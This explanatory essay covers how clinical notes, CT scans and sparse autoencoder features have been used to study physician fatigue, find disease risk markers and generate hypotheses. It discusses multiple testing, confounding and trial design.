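In *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023) used notes to study the doctors who wrote them. They had notes written by 60 physicians for 129,228 visits to one hospital's emergency department between 2010 and 2012. They trained a model to tell whether a note's author had worked at least five of the past seven days or was working their first shift in a week.

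The model is a logistic regression on measures that the team chose in advance, such as the length of the note and the share of words that express certainty. It is therefore not an example of reading features inside a deep network, although one of its inputs does come from a network. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the notes and calculated each note's perplexity,

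perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | earlier words)),

where *n* is the number of words and *p* is the probability that GPT-2 gave to the word that actually came next. If GPT-2 gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Formulaic notes have a low perplexity.

After a heavy week, physicians wrote more predictable notes, using fewer words like "think" and "believe" and more words like "clear" and "never". These links are weak: even the strongest, between workload and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is), had a correlation of −0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation. The complete model reached an AUROC of 0.601 on 11,772 held-out notes. The published 95% interval of 0.6006 to 0.6030 is too narrow for that many notes. The usual formula gives about 0.59 to 0.61, which is still above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

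The team split the notes by patient, so the same physicians appear in the training and test data. A physician who often works many days in a row and always writes formulaic notes could raise the AUROC without being tired. Comparisons that adjust for the individual physician are better evidence. They show higher model scores on overnight shifts, after weeks with irregular starting times, and when the physician had already seen more patients that day. The team had not trained the model on any of these measures.

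Hsu and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts worse decisions. Among 1,017 patients tested for a heart attack, the share of positive tests fell by 17.9% for each standard deviation increase in the score, which suggests that physicians were worse at choosing whom to test. The number of days worked had no detectable effect on this share. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?*, a news story about the later journal version, reports a drop of 19%. In the 2023 version, the estimate is only about twice its standard error, so the analysis needs to be repeated at another hospital.

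"Fatigue" may also be too narrow a name for the score. Notes about Hispanic and Black patients scored higher than notes about White patients. The difference was nearly four times the difference between overnight and other shifts for Hispanic patients, and more than twice as large for Black patients. Physicians' workloads did not vary with the patient's race. Hsu and colleagues see this as a sign of unequal care and use "fatigue" broadly, to include reduced attention. They also had a language model complete patient histories from the first sentence of real notes, and its versions scored 74% higher than the physicians' own (the abstract gives 17%). A language model does not get tired, so the score must respond to formulaic writing even when fatigue isn't the cause. "Formulaic writing" would be a safer name, and more formulaic notes about Black and Hispanic patients would still be worth investigating.

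A hospital can check the rota to see who has worked five days this week. The score would be useful only for detecting something the rota does not record, such as a bad night's sleep, and an AUROC of 0.60 is far too low for judging individual doctors. The score may also be out of date. *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* describes systems that turn a recorded conversation with a patient into a clinical note, and the wording of a note drafted by software may reveal little about the physician.

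### Searching thousands of features at once

Before training the model, Hsu and colleagues checked whether physicians with heavy and light workloads saw similar patients. They compared 154 reasons for coming to the emergency department and found significant differences in 10. This is reassuring, because chance alone would produce about 7.7 at a significance threshold of 0.05 (154 × 0.05).

The same arithmetic causes trouble when researchers search the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for links to an outcome. If they test 8,192 features at a threshold of 0.05 and none has a real link, they should still expect

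8,192 × 0.05 ≈ 410

false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it gives 0.05 / 8,192 ≈ 0.000006, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. The price is that the search will miss many weak but real links.

*Glyph* reports a search on this scale, using 20,391 abdominal CT scans of 14,652 Stanford patients, along with their radiology reports and laboratory results. Existing models turned each type of data into lists of numbers, and the team trained a separate SAE on each type. They then tested every feature against 141 diagnoses that first appeared in a patient's record one to four years after the scan. With 604,185 tests and a threshold of 0.05, chance would have produced about 30,000 significant results. The Bonferroni correction lowered the threshold to 0.05 / 604,185, or about 0.00000008.

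| | Reports | Images | Laboratory results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,315 | 343 | 627 | 4,285 |
| Pairs of feature and diagnosis | 467,415 | 48,363 | 88,407 | 604,185 |
| Significant pairs with raised risk | 858 | 2,251 | 1,354 | 4,463 |

Reports supplied 77% of the features but only 19% of the significant pairs. The p-values are somewhat too small because the team treated repeated scans of the same patient as independent.

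Most of the links held up in other patients. Of the 4,463 pairs, 69% were significant again in a separate group from the same hospital and 74% at a community hospital. At the Mayo Clinic, where the team tested only reports and images, the figure was 55%. But replication does not rule out confounding, since a confounder that operates at every hospital will produce the same link everywhere. The team therefore fitted

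log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ*T* + *r*(*W*),

where *p* is the probability of the diagnosis, *T* the feature's activation and *W* the set of possible confounders. The function *r* can take almost any shape, and θ measures what the feature adds. *W* contained age, sex, race, weight relative to height, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten other features. Only 27% of the links in the original Stanford data survived this adjustment.

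A feature for ascites, or fluid in the abdomen, lost 54 of its 68 links. Ascites accompanies many serious illnesses, so it predicts many diagnoses without necessarily contributing to them. A feature for cirrhosis kept its link with later liver cancer in all four groups of patients. Doctors already knew about this link, so the result mainly supports the method rather than adding to medical knowledge.

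The choice of confounders can change the result. The team excluded any candidate whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or more, to avoid adjusting for a consequence of the feature or a near copy of it. For an enlarged spleen, this automatic rule excluded liver disease, which had a correlation of 0.46. Liver disease was the most obvious confounder, since cirrhosis can cause both an enlarged spleen and liver cancer. With liver disease excluded, the spleen feature was still linked to later liver cancer, but the link weakened when the team adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings.

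### New markers and missing records

The team also compared the features with published risk markers. An AI agent screened 342,647 papers, and the team reconstructed 411 markers for 21 diagnoses from its own data. Adding ten features per diagnosis to a model with these markers raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774. AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.706 for sepsis but did not improve for dementia. The features contain useful information that the reconstructed markers lack, but they are not necessarily all new discoveries, because the comparison left out published markers that the team could not reconstruct.

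The image feature linked to the most diagnoses, 96 of 141, still has no clear name. Fifty-two of those links remained after adjustment, and tests that covered parts of the scans suggested that the feature depends on the liver, the spleen and nearby veins. The team suggests that it may be an unrecognised sign of disease. A feature linked to so many illnesses could also reflect poor general health, which is hard to adjust for completely. Until radiologists can describe what the feature looks like, other hospitals can test it only by running the same software.

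Other results may reveal gaps in medical records. The team used a language model to name each image feature from the accompanying radiology reports. Only 52.5% of the names passed a test on new patients, and the team concludes that radiologists do not consistently document nearly half of these findings. In one case, they looked at the scans and found severely swollen, fluid-filled bowel, which predicted later sepsis. But a name can also fail because a feature mixes several findings, so the true share of undocumented findings may be lower.

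A report feature for metastatic cancer had 32 links at Stanford. Most of them held at the community hospital, but none held at the Mayo Clinic. The team suspects that the hospitals assign codes differently. This is plausible because the feature's name still fit the Mayo reports, but comparing the codes with the patients' charts would test this more directly.

### Hypotheses in plain language

Researchers can also use SAE features to suggest hypotheses, then test them without the SAE. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a three-step method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They first train an SAE on embeddings of whole texts. They then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains. Finally, for each remaining feature, a language model reads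 texts with high and low activations and proposes several names. The team keeps the name that best predicts the feature's activations on other texts.

Each name becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks". To test it, the researchers have a language model mark which unseen texts fit the name, then compare the outcomes of those texts with the rest. The datasets were headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, none of them medical. Across these, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods.

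Movva and colleagues also proved how much predictive value can be lost in naming. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

|*S*(name) − *S*(feature)| ≤ (1 − *q*) / *r*.

Here *q* is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts matching the name that activate the feature, and the share of texts activating the feature that match the name. Similarly, *r* is the smaller of the share of texts that don't match the name and the share that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active in about 10% of discharge notes, and 30% of those patients are readmitted within a month, compared with 12% of the others, a difference of 0.18. If *q* is 0.9, grouping the notes by name instead of by feature can shrink this difference by at most 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so a difference of at least 0.07 must remain. If *q* is 0.8, the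 difference could shrink by up to 0.22, so the formula no longer guarantees any difference.

A significant hypothesis can still be about procedure. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), one hypothesis that distinguished Republican from Democratic speeches was that the speaker "requests unanimous consent for procedural actions". This probably reflects who was running the chamber more than what the parties believe. A method that adjusts for other variables the researcher chooses produced nearly the same hypothesis. In clinical notes, a template heading from the ward with the sickest patients could rank just as high.

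Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They cite an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did not beat those trained on the original hidden states. A hospital that wants to find notes about smoking can train a classifier or ask a language model. If it wants to learn what predicts missed appointments, it doesn't yet know which concepts to look for.

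Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery than for classification. If a feature for home oxygen misses half the relevant notes, a classifier based on it will miss them too. But once the feature has led researchers to consider home oxygen, they can search every note for it directly and stop using the SAE. It then matters less that another training run might have produced different features.

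Ahsan and Wallace's results on race fit this argument well, because SAE features helped them find troubling associations but did little to remove bias in realistic tasks. The argument has limits, though. Peng and colleagues acknowledge some good results with known concepts and propose medical uses without testing them. Several of them also developed the hypothesis method they present as a success.

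### From a feature to a change in care

A hospital should name a feature, test the name on new text, adjust for confounders and repeat the analysis elsewhere before asking whether an intervention based on the feature would help. For example, the name of the invented readmission feature for equipment or nursing care at home passed a test on new passages, but at a second hospital the feature also fired on "Home services: none". The hospital should count notes that record an actual service instead of relying on activations.

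Suppose it does this for 2,000 patients and separates those who were already frail on admission from the rest.

| Patients readmitted within 30 days | Home services arranged | No home services |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 24% of 800 | 28% of 200 |
| Not frail | 8% of 200 | 9% of 800 |
| All | 20.8% of 1,000 | 12.8% of 1,000 |

Overall, patients with home services are readmitted far more often, so a readmission model would learn to associate services with higher risk. But staff arrange services mainly for frail patients, who have a higher risk anyway. Among both frail and non-frail patients, those with services are readmitted slightly less often. Half of all the patients are frail, so weighting the two groups equally gives readmission rates of 16.0% with services and 18.5% without. A manager who cut home services because the model associates them with readmission could increase readmissions.

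The adjusted difference could still be due to chance or to something the hospital did not measure, such as whether the patient lives alone. If other hospitals find the same pattern, chance becomes a less likely explanation, but staff everywhere may choose patients for extra home nursing in similar ways. A trial that randomly decides which frail patients receive it would remove the effect of staff choice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 28% to 24%, the trial would need about 1,900 patients in each group.

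Coding review requires a less demanding test, because the hospital wants to find missing codes, not change a patient's health. Wu and colleagues used SAE features to explain the codes a model predicts. *Glyph* notes that some of its "future" diagnoses may be illnesses that patients already had but nobody had coded. A hospital could select charts in which a cirrhosis feature is active but the cirrhosis code is absent, mix them with charts found by keyword search and charts chosen at random, and give them all to coders who don't know how each was selected. The feature is worth using if coders find more missing codes per hour in its charts than in those from the keyword search.
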